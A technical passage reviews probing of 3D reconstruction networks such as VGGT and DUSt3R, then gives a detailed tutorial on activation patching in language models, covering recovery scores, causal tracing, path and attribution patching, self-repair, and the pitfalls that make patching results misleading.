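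One possible explanation is that computing a 3D point involves multiplying depth by the ray direction **d**, as in the formula that Depth Anything 3 uses, **t** + depth × **d**. A network could store depth and ray direction so that a linear probe can read either one, without storing their product.

In an invented example, half of the pixels look left and half look right, with a sideways slope *a* of −0.5 or 0.5. On each side, half show a surface at depth 1 and half a surface at depth 3. The sideways coordinate is *a* × depth, which is ±0.5 on the near surface and ±1.5 on the far one. The best linear formula in *a* and depth is 2*a*, which gives ±1 for both surfaces. Its R² is fairly high, at 0.8, but it puts near and far surfaces at the same sideways distance, so it gets the layout of the room wrong.

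The problem should be worse in the second photograph. *Revisiting Multi-View Stereo* (2026) gives the ray direction in the shared frame as R K⁻¹ **y** for a pixel **y**, where R is the camera's rotation and K is its intrinsic matrix. Computing the point therefore involves a further product, between rotation and pixel position, unless the network has already combined the two into a ray direction.

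The fundamental matrix also contains a product, in this case of translation and rotation, so linear probes should predict it somewhat poorly too. Their higher error is consistent with this, but the two studies don't report errors on a common scale. There could also be other explanations. For example, if a network stored the logarithm of depth, a linear probe for 3D points would fail even if every ray were the same.

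The product can't explain poor linear probe results at every layer. In the first version of their study, Gaubil and colleagues used a DUSt3R checkpoint with a linear output head, so its last layer must encode the pointmap linearly, apart from any fixed function applied at the output. If the product does explain the poor results, the gap between linear and five-layer probes should be large in the network's earlier blocks and disappear towards the end.

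A direct test would use the same activations and scenes throughout:

1. Train separate linear probes for depth, ray direction and camera position.
2. Combine their outputs with the formula **t** + depth × **d**.
3. Compare the resulting points with those from a linear pointmap probe and a five-layer one.

If the combined points were nearly as accurate as the five-layer probe's and much more accurate than the linear probe's, the product would explain most of the gap between those two probes. If the separate probes were also inaccurate, the network would have to store the geometry in some other form, or the five-layer probe would have to compute more of it. The ray probe needs a baseline that uses only pixel position, because in the first photograph the ray depends only on the pixel and the focal length.

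*RegimeVGGT* already contains part of this test. It fits linear probes to VGGT's image tokens for depth and for pointmaps in each photograph's own camera frame, and finds that the scores for both rise mainly in layers 11 to 18. But it divides each quantity's layer-to-layer gains by the largest one, so the results don't show whether depth is easier to read than points. It also fits a control on position, colour and edge strength, which the other two studies lack, but the control's score is the same at every layer and so cancels out of the gains. Publishing the R² values for each layer would allow readers to compare depth with points, and each probe with the control.

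Some evidence from network outputs fits the explanation. Wang and colleagues found that combining VGGT's depth and camera outputs gives more accurate points than its pointmap head does. Like Depth Anything 3, the network in *Déjà View* (2026) outputs depth and rays separately, with a linear head for the rays. These designs suggest that the separate quantities are easier to learn than the points, but they don't show how the middle layers store them.

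### Which activations to probe

Probes for pose and depth usually need different tokens. In VGGT, pose probes use the camera tokens and depth probes use the image tokens. The camera tokens start as learned vectors that contain no information about the photographs, so a probe on them before the first layer can only give one fixed answer for each token, which makes a useful baseline. Information about the cameras becomes readable from these tokens around layer 13, where the Sampson error drops sharply, but the image tokens may have held it earlier.

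DUSt3R has no camera token, so Bratulić and colleagues averaged the features of each decoder block. This difference could explain some of DUSt3R's early success. Averaging VGGT's image tokens too would make the comparison fairer. For VGGT-Ω, a pose probe should include the sixteen scene tokens, because Wang and colleagues built its camera head to use them together with the camera token.

Probing results also depend on whether the probe reads a layer's output before or after the network adds it to the residual stream. Gaubil and colleagues found that the pointmap error fell almost steadily from layer to layer when they probed after the addition, but was irregular when they probed before it, and those pointmaps were harder to interpret. This makes sense if a layer writes a correction. When the stream holds a depth of 1.2 metres and a layer corrects it to 1.0, the layer's own output contains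 only the change of −0.2. Probing after the addition is therefore better for finding the network's estimate so far. A probe on the output alone could still show what one layer writes, but its target should be the change in the estimate.

The design of the output head can change how quickly probe error falls with depth. Gaubil and colleagues trained DUSt3R-style and VGGT-style networks from scratch, each in three ways, and probed all six. With a linear head on the last layer, the error came close to its final value within the first few blocks. With a head that takes input from several layers, the error fell more slowly, especially in the VGGT-style network. It still fell quickly in networks trained first with the linear head and then with the multilayer head.

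DUSt3R went through this two-stage training, while VGGT and Depth Anything 3 had multilayer heads from the start. This difference in heads explains much of the difference in their curves. Gaubil and colleagues suggest that shortcuts from middle layers to the head spread the reconstruction over more layers, but they haven't established how. A slow curve is therefore weak evidence that a network needs many layers to solve the geometry.

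### Whether two photographs overlap

A network can match points between two photographs only if both show some of the same surface. In *What VGGT Knows About Overlap*, Ziliotto, Serafini and colleagues (2026) tested whether this *co-visibility* can be read from frozen VGGT activations. Their readout has about 7.5 million parameters, many more than a linear probe. It summarises each photograph's tokens at every layer, makes a separate prediction from each layer, and combines the predictions using weights that it computes for each pair of photographs.

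On pairs from the indoor dataset Gibson, the readout scored 0.85 and GPT-4o scored 0.58. The score is the number of pairs classed as overlapping in both the predictions and the labels, divided by the number classed as overlapping in either, at the best threshold. The difference was largest for pairs with less than 10% overlap, where the readout scored 0.84 and GPT-4o scored 0.34. Comparing VGGT's activations by cosine similarity, with no training, gave 0.50 on the full test, so much of the readout's score depends on its training. The readout generalised across datasets, losing at most 0.04 when Ziliotto and colleagues trained it on Gibson and tested it on HM3D, or the reverse.

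The weights on layers 0 to 12 were close to zero. For pairs with no overlap, the largest weight was on layer 17, whether VGGT processed two photographs or many. For overlapping pairs, the largest weight was on layer 15 when VGGT processed many photographs at once, but the largest weights were spread over layers 18 to 23 when it processed only two. Ziliotto and colleagues call layer 17 a "negative anchor" that rejects pairs without overlap, but acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

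Their ablations show that layer 17 isn't essential to the readout. A readout given only the last layer scored just 0.02 lower on pairs than one given all the layers. When several layers hold much the same information, a trained readout can favour one even though the others contain it too.

The evidence against the early layers is also less clear than the weights suggest. A readout limited to the first 12 layers scored only 0.30 on pairs, below the 0.47 of an ordinary vision transformer trained for the task. VGGT's early layers receive DINOv2 features, which should support a score of at least 0.47, so the readout may have scored low partly because it was poorly trained. Fitting the same simple probe separately at each layer, with several random starts, would show more reliably where information about overlap first appears.

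## How to run an activation patching experiment

A trained probe can predict from VGGT's later layers whether two photographs overlap, but this doesn't show that VGGT's reconstruction depends on that information. Activation patching can test whether it does. Most of the evidence on how to run these experiments comes from language models.

### The procedure

1. Choose a behaviour that the network performs reliably, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris".
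2. Build a matched pair. The clean input is the prompt above, and the corrupted input is "The Colosseum is in". Both need the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other.
3. Choose one number to measure the output. A *logit* is the raw score a language model gives each possible next token before the softmax. The *logit difference* here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".
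4. Run the network on both inputs and store the activations and outputs.
5. Run it again on the corrupted input, replace one component's activation with its clean value, and let the later layers recompute.
6. Compute the recovery score.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 for every component, on many pairs.
8. Confirm the components that stand out on new pairs.

Activation patching only tests how the model processes the difference between the two inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about which country each leads. Patching then finds components that respond to the person, but misses any that encode that the answer is a country, because both sentences have a country as the answer.

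Step 8 guards against chance results, since the head that does best out of 144 on one set of pairs will usually do a little worse on the next. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend inserting corrupted activations into every component outside the proposed set at once, using more varied inputs, and checking whether the behaviour persists.

Two quick checks catch coding errors. Replacing an activation with its own stored value should give a recovery score of 0. Replacing the whole residual stream after one layer, at every token, should give 1, because the later layers then receive what they received in the clean run. The second check doesn't work if an output head also takes input from earlier layers, as VGGT's depth head does.

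### The recovery score

With *M* for the output measure, the score is

recovery = (M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

Suppose, in an invented example, that the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run, which makes "Paris" about 55 times as likely as "Rome". It is −2.0 in the corrupted run, which makes "Rome" about 7 times as likely. Restoring one MLP's output at the last token of the landmark's name raises it to 2.5:

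(2.5 − (−2.0)) / (4.0 − (−2.0)) = 4.5 / 6.0 = 0.75

The replacement restores three quarters of the difference. A score below 0 means the replacement moved the output further towards "Rome", and a score above 1 means it overshot the clean output. The scores of separate components needn't add up to 1, because components interact.

Pairs with a small gap between clean and corrupted outputs can distort the average score. Suppose patching recovers 4.5 of a 6.0 gap on one pair, for a score of 0.75. If a second pair goes from 1.1 (clean) to 0.9 (corrupted) to 0.6 (patched), its score is −0.3/0.2 = −1.5, and the mean of the two scores is −0.38. Dividing the total change by the total gap gives 4.2/6.2 = 0.68, which is much closer to the score for the first pair, where the network clearly distinguished the inputs.

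### Where the method came from

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrowed the idea from statistics. A drug can affect a patient's health directly, or indirectly by causing headaches that the patient treats with aspirin, which also affects health. The paper treats a network's components like the aspirin, as steps through which the input affects the output. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" 0.14 times the probability of "she". With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. A patched run measures a component's *indirect effect*, which is the change in this ratio when the sentence still contains "nurse" but the component takes the value it had for "man". In a related test with pronouns, patching 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as patching all of them.

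*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) added a way to test what a component represents, called an *interchange intervention*. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one location stores the sum of the first two. The experimenter runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activation at that location with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, while the unpatched outputs are 6 and 15. This is a stricter test than a recovery score because the patched output must match a specific answer that neither input gives by itself. Such tests were passed in part by a network based on the language model BERT that judged how pairs of sentences were logically related with 88% accuracy.

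The sweep over every layer and token comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Its method, *causal tracing*, adds random noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "The Space Needle", then restores clean activations in one place at a time. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points, or 47% of the loss. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Based on this difference, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts.

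In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) moved from studying single components to studying a *circuit*, a connected set of components that carries out a task. They prompted GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the repeated name. The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass this information to the last token, where it makes another class, the *name movers*, attend less to "John". The name movers then copy "Mary" to the output.

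To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside it with their average activations on sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit accounted for most of the model's performance on the task but failed the most demanding tests. Finding the circuit was harder because backup heads take over when the name movers are switched off.

### Restoring clean values or inserting corrupted ones

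Putting a component's clean value into a corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting its corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain the difference between restoring clean activations in a corrupted run and inserting corrupted activations in a clean run. Suppose component C works only if both A and B have their clean values. Restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A in a clean run breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A is enough, but corrupting A does no harm while B still works. Restoring can therefore miss components that work only together, and inserting can miss components that can substitute for each other. Running both sweeps doubles the compute but covers both cases.

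A high score from restoring a component's clean activation shows that the information passes through that component, but does not necessarily show that the network computes it there. The clean activation of a late component reflects what earlier layers computed from the clean input, so the computation may have happened many layers before.

### Layers, heads, tokens or directions

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend first patching the residual stream at each layer and token, then patching MLP outputs and attention heads. The first, coarser sweep takes few runs and shows which tokens hold the information at each layer. The finer sweeps show which components put it there.

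Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested Meng and colleagues' shortcut of restoring several neighbouring MLP layers at once. With windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. A window can produce a strong peak even when each layer alone has only a weak effect, so Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first.

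It is also possible to replace only part of an activation. For a direction *u* of length 1, the patched activation is

h_patched = h_corrupted + [u · (h_clean − h_corrupted)] u

This changes the activation along *u* and nothing else, like replacing one slot in the toy depth network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extended interchange interventions to information spread across many neurons. This suits properties that share an activation with many others, as depth probably does. But the experimenter has to choose the direction, and an algorithm that searches for the largest effect may find a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that whole-activation patching kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen, whereas patching along learned directions produced unintended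 effects largely by changing those weights.

### Swapped inputs or added noise

Adding noise is convenient because it needs no second prompt. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum takes more work, but gives the network an ordinary input. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. Noise gave a clear peak in the effect of MLPs around layer 16, in line with the earlier study. This peak was two to five times as high as the one from swapping, depending on how many layers were restored together.

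The methods also gave different results for the indirect-object circuit. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. With probability as the output measure, each method found six of the 13 heads in the main classes, but not the same six. Noise found both heads that work against the correct name but none of the three name movers, while swapping found one head of each kind.

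This is probably because noise produces activations that never occur in the network's normal use. On clean sentences, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After a swap, they attended in the same way to the other name, but after noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that direct the name movers' attention gave a recovery score of 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise.

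Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and on some arithmetic tasks swapping gave a sharper peak than noise. They still recommend swapping wherever a suitable counterpart exists. Using noise also requires tuning its level, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that the model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used.

The choice of token to swap matters too. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers when they changed the second "John", but found all three with almost every method when they changed the first "John" and "Mary".

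### Probability or logit difference

Probability is easy to understand, but the same change in logits can have very different effects on it. If only two words are possible, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 increases the first word's probability from 27% to 73%. Raising the difference from 4 to 6 increases the probability from 98.2% to 99.8%. A component that always adds 2 to the logit difference would look important in the first case and nearly irrelevant in the second.

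Probability also can't fall below zero, which hides components that work against the correct answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the correct name had a probability of 0.03 on the corrupted sentence, so no replacement could lower it by more than 0.03. A head known to work against the correct name had an effect of −0.022, which didn't reach the detection threshold of −0.027. They detected the head when they measured logit difference instead.

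Both guides prefer logit difference, which also ignores components that raise all names equally. However, Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it can improve when a replacement simply breaks the network. In the invented example, if the replacement made "Paris" and "Rome" equally likely, the logit difference would rise from −2.0 to 0. The recovery score would be 2/6 = 0.33, although no information about the Eiffel Tower had been restored. Checking the two logits separately reveals the problem, because the logit of "Rome" falls while that of "Paris" doesn't rise.

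### Path patching

Ordinary patching lets a replacement affect everything after it. If patching head A changes the output, A may write to the output directly, or it may feed head B, which does. *Path patching*, which Wang and colleagues introduced, separates these routes:

1. Run the network on the original input with A's output taken from the other input and all other heads held at their original values. Record what B would now receive.
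2. Run the network on the original input again, changing only what B receives, and let everything after B recompute.

If the output changes in the second run, A affects it through B. The receiver can also be the logits or just one of B's inputs, such as its query.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits, using activations from sentences with three unrelated names. Patching the paths from three late heads, the name movers, strongly lowered the logit difference. Patching the paths into the name movers' queries then revealed four earlier heads that steer their attention. Zhang and Nanda found only part of the circuit with ordinary patching and concluded that finding all of it takes path patching and manual inspection.

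*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalised the technique into a framework for testing claims about which paths carry a behaviour. The number of paths grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so it makes sense to narrow the candidates first.

### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component and every pair. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. *Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all the effects at once:

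estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂M/∂a

The gradient ∂M/∂a, computed on the corrupted run, measures how fast the output measure M changes with the activation *a*. Estimating the effect of every component takes one forward pass on each input and one backward pass.

The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate. Suppose the MLP in the invented example outputs a single number, 0 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run, and that

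M = −2 + 1.8a + 0.225a²

The gradient at *a* = 0 is 1.8, so the estimated effect is 2 × 1.8 = 3.6. The true effect is 4.5, and the estimated recovery is 0.60 instead of 0.75.

Kramár and colleagues identify two cases where the estimate can miss an important component. The first is saturated attention. Suppose a replacement raises a head's match score for one token from −6 to 2. If the softmax covers only two tokens, the attention weight rises from 0.002 to 0.88. But the curve is so flat at −6 that the gradient gives an estimated rise of only 0.02. The second is cancellation. If a component has a direct effect of 5.0 and an indirect effect of −4.5, the total is 0.5. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.05.

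Their improved method, AtP\*, handles queries and keys by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after. To address cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. It then patches the highest-ranked components exactly, which exposes false positives, so the errors that matter most are important components ranked too low to be checked. Patching random groups of the remaining components together can bound the size of a missed effect.

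Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. They add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

correction = ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the activation difference and *H* contains the second derivatives of *M*. In the example, the correction is ½ × 2 × 0.45 × 2 = 0.9, and adding it to the first estimate of 3.6 gives the true effect of 4.5. Dividing the size of the correction by the size of the first estimate gives a reliability score, here 0.9/3.6 = 0.25. On Pythia-410M, flagging scores above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

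For large activation differences, the correction can overshoot, so Zhang and Wang also split the difference into smaller steps. These are the average errors on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Network and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
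| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well for the indirect-object task in two of the three networks. For factual recall, it leaves errors of about half the range, so exact patching is still necessary there.

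Other repairs also keep computation low. *RelP* (2025) replaces the ordinary gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces an output back through the network under modified rules. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses a few exact measurements to correct many estimates. This can work because the errors are systematic. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and a component's error on one set of prompts strongly predicted its error on another.

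A result from robotics suggests caution when using attribution patching in spatial work. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching's estimates with exact patching effects in π0.5, a network that controls a robot from camera images and spoken-style commands. The correlation was 0.09, too weak to distinguish from chance. Of all the changes tested, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for changing direction words in the commands, but exact patching gave a negative effect.

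### Practice in 2025 and 2026

*Whose Effect Is It?* describes normalised logit difference as standard. Zhang and Wang describe a common approach for large models, in which researchers use estimates that take little compute for the first sweep, then run exact patching on a shortlist. Researchers are still changing which estimate they use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, uses RelP to estimate the effect of restoring clean activations. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, note that researchers often combine methods, such as using probes or visualisations to check a circuit found by patching.

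Patching also works on vision transformers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) patched one that classifies sounds from spectrograms, which are images of a sound's frequencies over time. While the network processed a recording of rain, they replaced the first MLP's output with its output for a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The vacuum-cleaner logit rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network predicted "vacuum cleaner". Replacing the second or third MLP's output also changed the prediction.

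Cirillo and colleagues conclude that these early layers are causally responsible for the prediction. But an early MLP's output over the whole image can carry much of the input, so replacing it may change the answer for almost any pair of sounds. Zhang and Nanda set aside the large effects in GPT-2's first layers for a similar reason, since its first MLP matters whatever the task. Patching a few image patches at a time, on many pairs, would show more about how the network tells the two sounds apart.

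Kramár and colleagues are less confident in gradient estimates for whole layers than for heads or neurons, and recommend exact patching for layers where it is feasible. It should be feasible for most spatial networks. VGGT, for example, has 48 attention layers, so a sweep over whole layers takes 48 patched runs per pair. Attribution patching becomes useful when the sweep covers individual heads at individual image patches, which would take hundreds of thousands of runs with exact patching.

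## How activation patching can mislead

Exact patching avoids the errors of gradient estimates, but its scores can still mislead. Each score measures how the output changes in one artificial situation, and the patched component may affect the output differently in ordinary runs.

### Redundancy and self-repair

A component can contribute to a network's output and still score near zero, because later components compensate for its loss. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, backup heads compensate for the loss of the name movers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same pattern for whole layers in language models that recall facts. Knocking out one attention layer increased the effect of another, so it is unclear which layer is responsible for the answer. Spatial networks may have another source of redundancy, since several photographs can show the same surface.

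*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured how much the rest of a network compensates when a single attention head's output is replaced on ordinary text. A head's *direct effect* is what its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through later layers. If the direct effect is 0.5, and replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many late heads in several model families, but the amount varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the direct effect that was lost, so no fixed correction can turn a patching score into a head's true contribution.

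Some of the repair requires no backup component. Before computing the logits, a language model normalises the residual stream, dividing it by a number *S* that is proportional to the stream's length. If a head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number *S′*, which amplifies everything that remains. For a head in the last layer with no components after it, the change in the correct logit is

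change = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

In an invented example, the logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, so the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. Normalisation also makes zeroing a component riskier than swapping in another activation. For one head in Pythia-160M, among the tokens where its direct effect was largest, S/S′ exceeded 1 on 91% after a swap and on all of them after zeroing. Zeroing another head in the same model sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing to it.

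### Why the two directions disagree

Heimersheim and Nanda's logic gates showed that restoring clean activations and inserting corrupted ones can give different answers. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive exactly how the two scores are related. Here are invented outputs for the four possible runs:

| | Rest of the network clean | Rest of the network corrupted |
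|---|---|---|
| Component clean | 10 | 4 |
| Component corrupted | 9 | 0 |

Restoring the component in a corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 4, an effect of 4. Corrupting it in a clean run lowers the output from 10 to 9, an effect of 1. The difference between the two effects is the *interaction*:

interaction = clean − only this component clean − only this component corrupted + corrupted = 10 − 4 − 9 + 0 = −3

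The effect of corrupting a component equals the effect of restoring it plus the interaction, which here gives 4 − 3 = 1. Vaidvanathan and colleagues treat the restoring effect as the component's own effect, and the interaction as the amount by which that effect depends on the rest of the network. In the example, the component alone achieves 4 and the rest alone achieves 9, but together they reach only 10, so 3 units of their effects overlap. A positive interaction means the component relies on the others. For example, if the table read 10, 0, 4 and 0 in the same order, restoring would score 0 and corrupting would score 6.

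A component's "own effect" depends on which input is labeled corrupted. If the inputs are two ordinary sentences with the names swapped, either could be labeled clean. Reversing the labels changes the scores from 4 and 1 to −1 and −4, so the component's own effect changes from 4 to −1. Reporting both scores avoids having to choose which sentence is clean.

To see how much the difference matters, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in a model by each score and compared the rankings. For subject-verb agreement, where the two sentences differ in whether one word is singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, it was 0.919 when the corrupted sentence swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was only 0.15, so a list of important heads from one direction would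 be little help in predicting the list from the other.

Close pairs agree better because of a limit on the interaction's size:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the component) × (change in what bypasses it) × (greatest curvature)

The bypass is everything that reaches later layers without going through the component, such as the rest of the residual stream. Curvature measures how far the later layers depart from a linear response. If they respond linearly, the interaction is zero for any pair of inputs. If a closer pair halves the changes in both the component and the bypass, the limit on the interaction falls to a quarter, while the component's own effect falls only to about half.

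Making pairs as close as possible can hide relevant heads, however. With the swapped names, corrupting would leave all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, out of the top 26, probably because both sentences still repeat a name and the swap changes little that these heads respond to. The unrelated names remove the repetition and reveal the heads, but they also produce a large interaction.

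Vaidvanathan and colleagues don't recommend ranking heads by the restoring effect alone. Doing so would remove the interaction, but it would miss other heads. In GPT-2 small with unrelated names, the strongest name mover had a restoring effect of 2.575 and an interaction of −2.281, so corrupting it scored only 0.294. It ranked first by restoring but twelfth by corrupting. However, nine heads that help to detect the repeated name had restoring effects near zero, because their output is useful only if later heads are also working normally. All nine ranked in the top 26 by corrupting, but only one did by restoring. The interaction can therefore help indicate what kind of role a head plays.

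The interaction doesn't identify which other components are involved. Four backup heads had negative interactions, which suggested that they duplicate the name movers. Only patching the heads together revealed that three of the four had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were corrupted. It also revealed that the effect of another backup head, whose interaction was small, grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were corrupted, as a true substitute's should.

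Adding up single-head scores can't always predict the effect of corrupting a group of heads. Corrupting the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help a little when the circuit works, but push towards the wrong name when it doesn't.

### Activations the network never produces

A patched run combines activations from two inputs, and the combination may be one that no single input would produce. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping individual numbers will eventually produce a point outside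 the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. They also measured a shift away from natural activations in three common kinds of intervention, including patching along learned directions.

Many claims still hold if such a shift has no effect on the later layers. The shift is dangerous when it activates part of the network that is otherwise inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that answers "class A" when the sum of three hidden units is positive. The third unit is inactive for every natural input. They add the average difference between the two classes to both natural examples of class B, and both answers change to A. In one example, the positive score comes from the first unit, which natural class A inputs also use. In the other, it comes entirely from the third unit. Both outputs seem to confirm that the researcher has found how the network recognises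 class A, even though the second depends on a unit that no natural input activates.

Checking which units become active exposes the problem in this example. Grant and colleagues also suggest moving the patched activation to the nearest point in the region spanned by natural class A activations. This cancels the change of answer, which they take as confirmation that the effect was artificial. But it also cancels the change that used the first unit. In both cases, the nearest point is halfway between the two natural class A activations, and no input produces that point either. If an effect disappears after this correction, that is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the original finding was false.

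A patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In a larger version of the example, the patched network output A until a separate context signal passed 0.75, then switched to a third class. Without the patch, a signal just above 0.75 would not cause that switch. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched activations are from natural ones and repeating the intervention in varied contexts. For learned directions, they also add a training penalty that keeps patched activations near the average of natural activations with the same feature values. This reduces the risk of hidden routes but does not rule them out. In a synthetic test, the penalty cut the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with and without it.

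### The subspace illusion

Patching along a single direction can change the output in exactly the expected way even if the network doesn't use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a toy network. It takes a number *x*, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

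The third value carries the signal. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

Patching from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1, along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third value would give the same output, but this patch leaves the third value unchanged. It changes the output because its direction combines the first value, which differs between the inputs, with the second, which affects the output.

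Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used an optimisation method to find directions that control which of the two names the model prefers, based on the order in which the names appear. One direction was in the hidden values of the MLP in layer 8, and the other was in the residual stream after that layer. The scores are the share of the logit difference that the patch removed, and a score above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average:

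| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual-stream direction passes both checks. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the part that the MLP's output weights discard, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the correct answer. Such directions are easy to find in an MLP because its output weights map 3,072 hidden values to 768, which discards at least three quarters of the dimensions. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. The effect of a learned direction is therefore poor evidence that the MLP learned to represent the feature.

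Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They see these directions as facts about the geometry of activations, and argue that the test can reject a good explanation. In the toy network, they take the third value, which clearly carries the signal, and remove the part of its direction that the output weights map to zero. Patching along the remaining direction gives 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the intended change.

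That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length of 0.45. Patching normally uses a direction of length 1, here (0, 0.89, 0.45), which gives the full 5, so the third value passes the test. The illusory direction also passes, because removing its ignored part leaves the same vector. The test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in the toy network, which supports the broader point in the reply. In GPT-2, comparison with the whole MLP provides separate evidence.

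Wu and colleagues also question whether the MLP result is meaningful. Patching the MLP direction made the model give the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find relevant structure. The logit difference can drop by half without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that halving it is a large effect for one component, because three such components together would change the answer. Both points are reasonable, and they are good reasons to report how often the answer changes alongside the average effect.

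The objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction trained this way may just produce the other fact's answer, and would probably not work on new facts. The name experiment doesn't have this flaw, because its test sentences used new names, objects and templates.

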